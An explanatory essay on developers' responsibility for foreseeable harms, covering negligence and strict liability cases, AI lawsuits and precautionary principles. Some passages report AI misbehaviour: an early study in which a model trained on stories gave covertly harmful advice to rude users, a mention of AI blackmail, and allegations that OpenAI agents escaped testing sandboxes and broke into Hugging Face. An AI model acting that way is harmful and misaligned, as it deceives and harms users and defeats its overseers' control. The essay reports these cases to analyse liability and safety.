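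A model can also pick up habits from stories with no AI in them. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful adviser, who responds with advice that sounds friendly but does harm. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with users who stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users.

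Models copied some characters more than others. In one experiment, helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another. The model, Kimi-K2.6, showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 percent. If this pattern holds more widely, a kindly adviser who secretly takes revenge may be a worse influence on an AI assistant than an openly murderous robot.

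So far, these experiments give little reason to stop writing cautionary tales. Extra bad examples had small or inconsistent effects, and developers can add good ones or leave out text they don't want. The experiments do give developers a reason to test how their training text affects a model's behaviour. They also make it harder to treat AI's behaviour as confirmation of old fears. If a model blackmails someone partly because it was trained on text about machines that do, the blackmail is a real hazard, but it is weaker evidence that any intelligent machine would behave that way.

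### A test for arguments that lean on a story

Anyone who meets a story in an argument for or against a technology can put it through five steps:

1. State the claim in one sentence, without the characters or the plot. "A machine can carry out an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose" survives this step. "Remember Frankenstein" does not.
2. Look for evidence that the claim is true of the technology in question, and give the story itself no weight.
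3. Try to draw the opposite moral from the same story. If that is easy, the story can't help to choose between them.
4. Count the steps the story needs and estimate how likely they all are. Then ask how else the same harm could happen.
5. Compare the story with the real decision. Check whether the developer can stop or repair the technology, who gains from it, and who would suffer if nobody built it.

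## What developers owe once a harm is foreseeable

A developer with good evidence of a possible harm has to decide what it owes the people who might suffer it. Moral philosophers and judges both start with what the developer knew and what it would have learned with reasonable effort.

### When ignorance is an excuse

In the 1940s, doctors gave premature babies high concentrations of oxygen to help them breathe. The oxygen damaged the babies' eyes and blinded about 10,000 of them before researchers established the cause in the early 1950s. Hardly anyone blames those doctors, because they had no way of knowing. In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith imagined a later doctor who unknowingly blinds a baby with the same treatment. He is at fault for his ignorance because he hasn't read the issue of his medical journal that described the danger.

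Smith called the failure to read the journal a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. Nearly everyone agrees that the doctor is to blame for not reading it. It is less clear that he is also to blame for giving the oxygen that blinded the child, since he meant well and believed it was safe. Another doctor might skip the same journal but never treat a premature baby, and so harm no one. If people are to blame only for what they can control, the two doctors are equally blameworthy.

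A developer doesn't need to settle that puzzle, because on either view it should have looked for the danger when it had the chance. Its ignorance is a fault if there was some reason to look and it had the means to do so, but didn't. By this standard, Thomas Midgley's colleagues were not at fault for missing the effect of CFCs on ozone. The synthetic biologists who liked the idea of mirror bacteria in 2019 had a partial excuse, because nobody had yet connected the relevant biological findings, but they could have consulted an immunologist.

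Some developers avoid a study because they suspect what it would find. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and courts often treat it as equivalent to knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

### Whether scientists are a special case

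Some scientists have argued that these duties shouldn't apply to research. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1947 that a scientist who had to make sure people used his discoveries only for good would have little time left to discover anything. He thought society gained enough from science to justify freeing scientists from that burden.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for recklessness and negligence. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Scientists could be exempt only if knowledge mattered more than everything else. Societies clearly don't believe that, since they forbid experiments on people without their consent, however much the experiments might reveal. Scientists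 can let outside reviewers do some of the work of foreseeing harm, but then they have to give the reviewers some say over the research.

Douglas limits the duty to what other competent scientists could have foreseen at the time, which answers much of Bridgman's objection. When James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, neither he nor his colleagues could have predicted that it would make an atomic bomb possible. After the discovery of fission in late 1938, many physicists recognized within weeks that a bomb might be possible. The duty is therefore light for most basic research and grows as an application becomes easier to foresee.

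Bridgman's objection still has some force. Consulting outsiders takes time, and a vague duty of foresight may lead conscientious researchers to abandon work whose dangers are merely imaginable while careless ones continue. A duty to make specific checks, such as showing a plan to specialists in the fields it might affect, is easier to follow and harder to ignore.

### Harm done by someone else

When a criminal misuses a product, the criminal and the developer can both be at fault for the harm, though developers often blame only the criminal. In 1962, boys from an English youth prison escaped from an island where they were working, while the officers supervising them slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) that the government could be liable. The officers were there to stop the boys from escaping and doing damage, so the boys' choices did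 not excuse the officers' neglect.

The principle needs a limit, or the maker of a kitchen knife would be responsible for every stabbing committed with it. A developer's share of the responsibility is larger if the particular misuse is easy to predict, if the product lets people do something they couldn't easily do otherwise, and if the developer could prevent the misuse without much expense or difficulty. Legislators sometimes set the limit themselves, as the US Congress did in 2005 when it protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their guns.

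AI agents raise a related problem, because they can do harm that no person chose. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that a California law bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. A victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

### Responsibility shared among many people

Large projects have hundreds of contributors, and each may think someone else is checking for danger. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In 2007, a design fault made a magnet unit at CERN's Large Hadron Collider explode during a test. Eric Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnet, who was "dumbfounded" that engineers had missed a simple balance of forces when designing the magnet and again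 in four separate reviews.

It makes more sense to hold each person responsible for doing their own part carefully, and whoever can stop the project responsible for the whole, than to divide a fixed amount of responsibility among contributors. If responsibility were divided that way, a company could reduce everyone's share to almost nothing by hiring more people. An engineer who reports a fault and is overruled has done most of what she owes, and her manager can no longer plead ignorance of the fault.

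Joint and several liability addresses part of this problem. Where it applies, a victim can recover the full loss from any one party whose negligence contributed to it, and that party then has to pursue the others for their shares.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is legal fault for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The best-known attempt to define reasonable care came from a shipping accident. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, struck a tanker and sank. The man in charge of her had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand, deciding the case in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), wrote that an owner should take a precaution if:

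B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, P has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose a laboratory could install a $200,000 seal to prevent a leak that would do $50 million of damage. If the chance of a leak is one in 100, the expected loss, P × L, is $500,000, and the laboratory is negligent if it doesn't buy the seal. If the chance is one in 1,000, P × L is only $50,000, and the laboratory can reasonably decide not to buy it. Engineers can usually estimate this probability from past leaks.

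The formula behaves very differently if the possible loss is the death of everyone alive. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, a little less than US agencies typically use, makes L $80 quadrillion. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $10 billion. The result depends on how much the measure lowers the chance of catastrophe:

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | P × L | Does the company owe the measure? |
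|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 8 million | $10 billion | Break-even |
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million | No |

Informed people can disagree about the right row by a factor of a million, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check their estimates against. A company could therefore defend almost any decision by choosing its own P, and a critic could demand almost any precaution by claiming that P is above one in 8 million, which is very hard to disprove. The formula still helps with cheap measures. If the measure cost $10 million instead of $10 billion, reducing the risk by one in 8 billion would justify it.

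The threat of damages is also a weak incentive when the loss is this large, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a one in a million risk of killing everyone, the expected harm is $80 billion, but its expected payment is at most $1 million, and no court would exist to collect it if everyone died. Insurance would not cover the difference. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

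Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually ask them to decide whether the defendant behaved as a reasonably careful person would have, which lets jurors weigh factors that are hard to quantify, such as whether the people at risk had any say.

### Small risks that are cheap to avoid

In October 1951 the crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire, and damaged the wharf and two other ships. The wharf's owners and the ships' owners sued separately, and both cases reached the Privy Council in London, then Australia's highest court of appeal.

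The wharf owners lost in 1961 because the court accepted that the crew could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The shipowners won in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* in 1966, with different evidence about the same fire. The wharf owners would have risked their own claim by arguing that fire was foreseeable, because their welders had started it and local law barred claims by anyone whose own carelessness had contributed to the damage. The shipowners did not face that risk, and the judge at their trial found that a competent ship's engineer would have known there was a slight chance of fire.

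Lord Reid held that a reasonable person ignores a real but small risk only with a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The engineer had no such reason, since spilling the oil was illegal and wasted fuel, and he could have stopped it at no cost. Lord Reid contrasted this with *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside a ground. Players had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the club was not liable.

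So a developer can't excuse itself merely by showing that a harm was unlikely. It also has to explain why it didn't take the available precautions, and it needs a better explanation if they were cheap. The two cases also show that a court's view of what was foreseeable depends on who is suing and what evidence they have an interest in producing.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, anyone who carries on an activity that is dangerous even when done carefully must pay for the harm it causes, without any proof of carelessness. The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. The modern American rule requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable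 care, and that it not be in common use.

One advantage of strict liability for new technologies is that victims do not have to show what a careful developer would have done when nobody yet knows what careful work looks like. It also gives developers a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, not just to do it more carefully. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should apply strict liability to some advanced AI systems. Because nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, he also proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

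It is uncertain whether courts would agree. Many people use AI, which counts against calling it abnormal, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A judge might also decide that better safeguards would have prevented a particular accident, in which case ordinary negligence law would be enough.

Strict liability can also require foreseeability. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent spilled at a tannery had seeped through the floor and contaminated a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable under *Rylands*, because no reasonable person at the time of the spills would have foreseen that kind of damage.

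### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

European Union law has made producers strictly liable for defective products since a 1985 directive. But producers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, when they put the product into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the test is the most advanced knowledge the producer could have had access to, regardless of what the rest of the industry knew. The court's adviser said that a European producer could not be expected to know of, for example, a discovery that a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal.

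This turns Holly Smith's distinction into a legal rule. The defence would have been available to a maker of CFCs in 1930 but not to a seller of leaded petrol.

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules for products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It keeps the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but a manufacturer now has to show that this was true the whole time the product was under its control, not only on the day it went on sale. Refrigerator makers lose control of their products when they sell them. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it may stay in control for years, and research published in that time can defeat the defence.

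Manufacturers are also responsible for defects caused by a software update, or by their failure to supply one needed for safety. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the victim to prove. Member states may withdraw the defence for particular types of product if they can show a public interest in doing so.

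The directive would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, and the agents were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not put on the market. The directive generally does little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

### Why courts struggle with harms that have not happened

Courts award damages after an injury, so someone who fears an irreversible disaster needs an injunction, a court order to stop the activity beforehand. Courts generally have the power to halt work that endangers life. In a 1946 case about coal mining that might make the ground sink beneath a railway, an American appeals court said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But in 1997, a judge in Hawaii compared estimated costs and probabilities and refused to stop NASA from launching the Cassini spacecraft,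 which carried nearly 33 kilograms of plutonium.

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) lost in both American and German courts. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked the federal court in Hawaii to stop the machine, in case it made a black hole that destroyed the Earth. The judge dismissed the case that September without deciding whether the LHC was safe. The US government had paid for less than a tenth of the machine and did not control it, so the environmental law that Wagner and Sancho relied on did not apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm does not entitle someone to sue. The same year, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted the German government to act against the experiments. It held that she had to explain coherently how the alleged damage would occur, however great that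 damage might be.

Johnson argues that judges can't simply rely on experts in such cases. CERN has said that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research, and all five members of the group that assessed the machine's safety in 2008 came from CERN's theory division. A full assessment may also need facts that the experiment is meant to discover. For instance, how fast a stable black hole would grow depends on how many dimensions space has, which the LHC might help to establish. And a very low estimate of risk may rest on a flawed argument, the problem that Ord and colleagues described.

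Johnson also points out that the safety argument kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams calculated that the LHC might. CERN then relied on the theory that black holes evaporate. After a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004, CERN commissioned new work. Johnson thinks this history could suggest that the physicists had settled on their conclusion before they had an argument for it. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on the safety reports, later called them a "foregone conclusion". A kinder interpretation is that physicists fixed each gap in the argument when someone found it, as reviewers should.

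Johnson proposes that judges evaluate the people behind the argument and its structure, since they can't evaluate the physics. They would ask whether the assessors' careers depended on the answer, how the organization treats dissent, and how many judgment calls the argument requires. They would also compare what scientists say in defence of their experiment with what they say elsewhere. Unfavourable answers would be sensible reasons to order an independent review but weaker reasons to ban an experiment, because every field has a shared culture and a complicated argument may still be correct.

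An independent commission may be better suited than a court to such a review. In 2014 Johnson and another law professor, Michael Baram, called for one to examine RHIC, the collider at Brookhaven. The main safety assessment dated from 1999, and the laboratory had since changed how it ran the machine. A commission could hire physicists and question them for months, and nobody would first have to prove an injury.

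### The suit against five AI companies

On November 12, 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court. According to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*, they want an order that would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model and stop work on AI that improves itself without human oversight.

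The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

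The nonprofits quote the companies' executives to show that the companies foresaw the harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Elon Musk, who said AI could destroy civilization. It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. The nonprofits use these statements, along with the break-in at Hugging Face and later incidents, to argue that the companies know their systems are dangerous and know they can't reliably control them.

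The quotations are good evidence that the companies knew of this kind of harm, but they vary in quality. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. A man who sued OpenAI in Hawaii over the same fears also used that remark, but admitted in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was probably joking. Amodei's 25 percent was a serious estimate, but it covered the whole future of AI, and a judge deciding about the next model needs to know how much that model adds to the danger.

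The nonprofits face several obstacles. Before they filed, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were doubtful about suing before a disaster. Private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. This requirement is therefore easier to meet than the one that stopped the collider suits.

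The order may be harder to obtain. A judge would have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another and then supervise five companies' research. The companies can also point out that a 2025 California law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not forbid them to build better models. The nonprofits cite the state's policy of promoting safe development to support their own case. By November 13 no company had filed a response and no court had ruled.

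### The states' cases

State attorneys general are in a stronger position because they can sue on the public's behalf without having lost anything themselves. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses OpenAI of deceiving people about the safety of ChatGPT and creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026) reports that in September Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. That motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida asked for the order, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

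On October 14, eight other attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of selling ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. The states also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

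California's suit, filed on November 16, uses foreseeability most directly. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in networks, removed their safeguards for testing, ran them in a flawed test environment, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

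If those allegations are true, the kind of harm was foreseeable, since a sealed test environment exists to prevent break-ins. OpenAI has said it strengthened safeguards across its research systems and notified the organizations affected. California's case is easier for a court to handle than the nonprofits' because it concerns things that have happened and precautions that ordinary experts can assess. That focus also makes it less relevant to whether anyone should build a more capable model.

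A company that slows down can also face a lawsuit. AI users have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow their development, and in November a federal judge refused to separate SpaceX's AI division from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

### Whether using warnings as evidence would silence developers

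If a court treats an executive's warning as an admission, other executives may decide to say nothing. American courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, so candor exposes a company to legal risk.

Particle physicists have already behaved this way. After a dispute over published odds of disaster at an earlier collider, they avoided giving any for the LHC. CERN's chief scientist told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that its officials had been instructed to say that the probability of disaster was zero, rather than very small. Johnson describes a talk at CERN in which an audience member praised John Ellis for "very wisely" not mentioning probability, and Ellis agreed. Ellis also said that he had contacted the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, and obtained a statement that Rees had never made an estimate. No court had found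 against the physicists, but they were worried about how the public would react to a number.

Companies have kept quiet about more ordinary dangers too. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, a company president, wrote to a lawyer at another asbestos company that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Decades later, victims' lawyers used his letters to prove that the industry had known of the danger.

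Staying silent about a danger gives a developer limited protection, because courts ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. Independent scientists have described the dangers of AI at length, so an AI company that had never mentioned them could not easily claim ignorance. A company can also be liable for failing to warn its customers of a known danger, and securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose serious risks to investors. Anthropic's statement about insurance came from such a disclosure. Voluntary warnings, such as an executive's frank estimate of the chance of catastrophe, are the most likely to disappear. Governments and the public would then lose estimates from people who have seen unreleased models.

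Some existing rules keep the fear of legal penalties from discouraging people from fixing or reporting dangers. In most American courts, a victim can't use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because otherwise owners might leave the danger in place. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA have usually avoided penalties. A similar rule for AI could protect companies that promptly report dangerous test results, while leaving them liable for any harm they cause.

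Even without new legislation, judges can limit what a warning proves. They can fairly use one to show that a company knew about a kind of harm, but it would be unfair to treat a guess made in an interview as a measured probability, or to assume that a company that warns is more dangerous than one that doesn't. Judges should give more weight to what the company did next. A warning that agents might escape is evidence of care if the company then tightened its test environment, and of recklessness if it kept running the same tests with the same weaknesses.

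## Choosing a precautionary rule

Courts usually judge a developer after harm has happened, but the developer has to decide beforehand, often without a reliable estimate of the probability of harm. The Hand formula is then little help because it requires that probability. Governments and philosophers have proposed precautionary principles for such cases. All allow action before there is proof of harm, but they differ widely in how much they require.

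### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known precautionary rule is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in June 1992. Under this principle, a government facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

In January 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger rule. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, applies whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". They called for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically",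 and for an open and democratic process for considering every alternative, including not going ahead.

| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to health or the environment |
| What has to happen | Governments stop using uncertainty as an excuse for delay, if the measure is cost-effective | Someone takes precautions, with no stated limit on cost |
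| Who has to prove their case | Not stated | Whoever proposes the activity |

A pesticide that might cause mild rashes would fall under the Wingspread statement but not under Principle 15. Mirror bacteria would fall under both, though a government relying on Principle 15 could still refuse a precaution that cost too much.

Placing the burden of proof on developers means they must meet a set standard of evidence before going ahead. Otherwise, their opponents would have to meet one before they could stop the work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that this burden does not require developers to prove absolute safety, which nobody could do. If the law treats a product as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for harm. American drug companies have a reason to run tests because they have had to submit evidence of safety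 since 1938.

### Jonas and the worse forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed that when a technology could threaten humanity's existence, people should give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to a forecast of great benefit.

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that older systems of ethics dealt with acts whose effects were close at hand, while modern technology affects people who are far away or not yet born. Knowing the consequences had therefore become a duty, he wrote, but people's ability to predict them lagged behind their ability to act.

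He gave several reasons for giving more weight to the worse forecast. Evolution works by small changes and can survive many mistakes, but engineers take large steps and may get few chances to correct an error. Technologies also gain momentum, so people who were free to decline the first step may find later ones hard to refuse. Collingridge soon described a similar problem, which he called entrenchment. Finally, human beings already have something of enormous value to lose, including the judgment they would need to correct their mistakes.

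Jonas also compared new technology to gambling. People may bet their own money, and nearly every action puts others at some risk. But he held that nobody may stake humanity's existence, because we have a duty to ensure that it continues. His one exception allowed a leader to risk everything to prevent a supreme evil, but not to gain a supreme good, since people can live without the best possible future. On this view, a company could not justify a risk of extinction by promising abundance, but it might by showing that its technology would prevent extinction from another cause.

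The ethicists John Harris and Søren Holm objected to giving bad news extra weight because anyone who systematically discounts reassuring evidence will end up with a false picture of the world. The philosopher Stephen John distinguishes ordinary science, which aims at truth, from the science regulators use, which aims to prevent harm. A toxicologist can report that a chemical is probably safe, and a regulator can still restrict it because a mistake would do so much harm. Jonas's rule is easier to defend as advice about what to do than about what to believe.

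He also thought it unjust to mock alarmists afterward because "it did not turn out so bad after all" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*). People make such prophecies to avert the disaster. That is a fair defence of some warnings, but it would equally protect those that were simply wrong.

### When a rule forbids every option

Jonas's rule is hard to apply if stopping could also end in disaster. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American law professor Cass Sunstein raised this problem for strong precautionary principles in general, and concluded that such a principle "leads in no direction at all". It requires regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But it also forbids regulation, because regulation creates risks of its own.

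Doctors often give antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection, but heavy use breeds resistant bacteria. A rule against every possible risk to health would forbid both giving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people overlook such conflicts because they tend to look at one danger at a time.

The philosopher Per Sandin replied that precaution makes sense only in a particular context, which for the surgeon is infection. But Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, answers that nothing justifies leaving a serious and plausible side effect out of the decision. The economist Alan Randall's better reply is that hardly anyone defends the rule Sunstein attacked. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Sunstein's objection is therefore stronger against the Wingspread statement, which any threat of harm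 can trigger, than against Principle 15.

The history of asbestos and leaded petrol suggests that even the weaker versions have some effect, because they take away lack of proof as an excuse for waiting. Companies and officials used that excuse in both cases, often for decades. Critics still call the weaker versions trivial, on the grounds that no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions.

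Limiting the rule to catastrophes does not fully solve the problem. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson considered a rule that requires people to prevent any activity that might cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, and pointed out that the precaution might cause one too. For example, nobody can rule out that a ban on a new source of energy would lead to poverty, then war, and then a nuclear exchange. Manson compared the rule to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. But another god might punish people for believing, so the same reasoning also supports disbelief.

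Manson's objection defeats any rule that a mere possibility can trigger. The obvious fix is to require a minimum level of evidence, such as a mechanism that scientists find credible. This rules out most invented catastrophes, including the falling pencil. But Steel points out that the side effects of a precaution sometimes meet the same standard of evidence, in which case the rule would forbid the precaution it had just required.

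### Peterson's theorem

A more technical objection came from Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. Martin Peterson, a philosopher, tried to prove that no precautionary principle can serve as a rule for choosing between actions. He used "fatal" for any outcome bad enough to call for precaution. His second and stronger theorem has four conditions:

1. **Precaution.** If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, prefer the act that is less likely to do so, provided that neither chance is negligible and the difference is large enough.
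2. **Trade-offs.** If an act becomes less likely to have an excellent result and more likely to have a merely good one, some noticeable reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for the loss.
3. **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
4. **Total order.** Any two acts can be compared, nobody prefers each of two acts to the other, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

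No rule can satisfy all four conditions. Suppose a project has a fair chance of an excellent result and some chance of a fatal one, and engineers design a safer version that makes both results less likely. The second condition implies that they can adjust the design until the two versions are equal in value. But the safer version is still less likely to be fatal, so it is strictly better under the first condition, which contradicts the two being equal. Peterson concluded that the first condition should be rejected, though he allowed that precaution might still guide what people believe.

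*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) accepts the theorem's logic but rejects three of its assumptions. The theorem requires a full list of possible outcomes, and in some of the most important cases nobody has one. When Midgley's team made CFCs, no one foresaw damage to the ozone layer. The second condition assumes that ordinary benefits can compensate for a fatal risk, which many supporters of precaution deny. The first condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. It would therefore rank an act with a 1 percent chance of each of five different disasters above an act with a 2 percent chance of one disaster, which is not a cautious choice.

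Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, then showed that a similar conflict remains under much weaker assumptions. It arises if, in just one pair of acts, the act noticeably more likely to be fatal is still acceptable, because the first condition rules that act out. Options need not have a complete ranking, and benefits need not exactly offset risks.

Given Stewart's result, anyone who thinks a benefit could ever justify a noticeably higher chance of a fatal outcome has to give up the first condition as a rule without exceptions. Societies that allow cars have already given it up for ordinary deaths. A person could still hold that nothing justifies a noticeably higher chance of human extinction. That position is consistent but demanding, and it does not help in choosing between options that carry the same chance of extinction.

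### Maximin with conditions

Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) observe in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that many philosophers deny there is a single precautionary principle, but that more and more of them defend a special one for catastrophes. Several of these special principles start from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, but on its own it can be absurdly cautious, since following it would mean giving up a huge and nearly certain benefit to avoid a slightly worse result in an unlikely case.

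In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited maximin to situations that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The feared outcomes are realistic.

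Suppose a government must decide whether to let farmers use an engineered microbe in place of fertilizer. The microbe is worth $100 billion if it is harmless, but it could spread, ruin the soil and cause a famine. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

| Option | Microbe is harmless | Microbe is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release the microbe | 100 | −1,000 |
| Keep using fertilizer | 10 | 10 |

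Let p be the probability that the microbe is dangerous. The expected value of releasing it is:

100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

If p is 5 percent, the expected value of release is $45 billion, compared with $10 billion for fertilizer, so a government that maximizes expected value releases the microbe. A government that follows maximin keeps the fertilizer, because a gain of $10 billion is better than a loss of $1,000 billion.

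The table alone does not contain enough information to apply Gardiner's version. If the 5 percent comes from a long record of similar releases, his first condition fails and the government can go by expected value. Suppose instead that it is only a best guess, with experts' estimates running from 1 to 30 percent. If the country also has plenty of food and soil scientists find the danger credible, all four conditions hold and the government keeps the fertilizer. In a country where people are already starving, Gardiner's rule does not apply, because they care a great deal about the extra food and the second condition fails.

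If the probability rises from 5 to 10 percent and nothing else changes, the expected value of release falls to minus $10 billion, and expected value and maximin both favor fertilizer. The two rules favor different options only when p is below about 8.2 percent, the point at which release and fertilizer have equal expected value. Maximin does not depend on the probability, so it would favor fertilizer even if the danger were one in a million. The experts' disagreement matters for comparing expected values because their estimates lie on both sides of 8.2 percent. If all the estimates had been below 8 percent, release would have had the higher expected value whichever expert was right.

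Expected-value reasoning can also justify more caution than it seems to. A famine does more damage than its cost in dollars suggests. If the government counts that loss as twice as bad as its dollar cost, the break-even probability drops to about 4.3 percent, so at 5 percent the government should keep the fertilizer. Some economists and philosophers think this makes a separate precautionary rule unnecessary when people know the probabilities.

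A very unlikely outcome can reverse maximin's recommendation, which is a worse problem than its caution. If someone found any chance, however small, that relying on fertilizer could cost $1,001 billion, maximin would then favor releasing the microbe. Gardiner's fourth condition helps only if the new danger isn't realistic.

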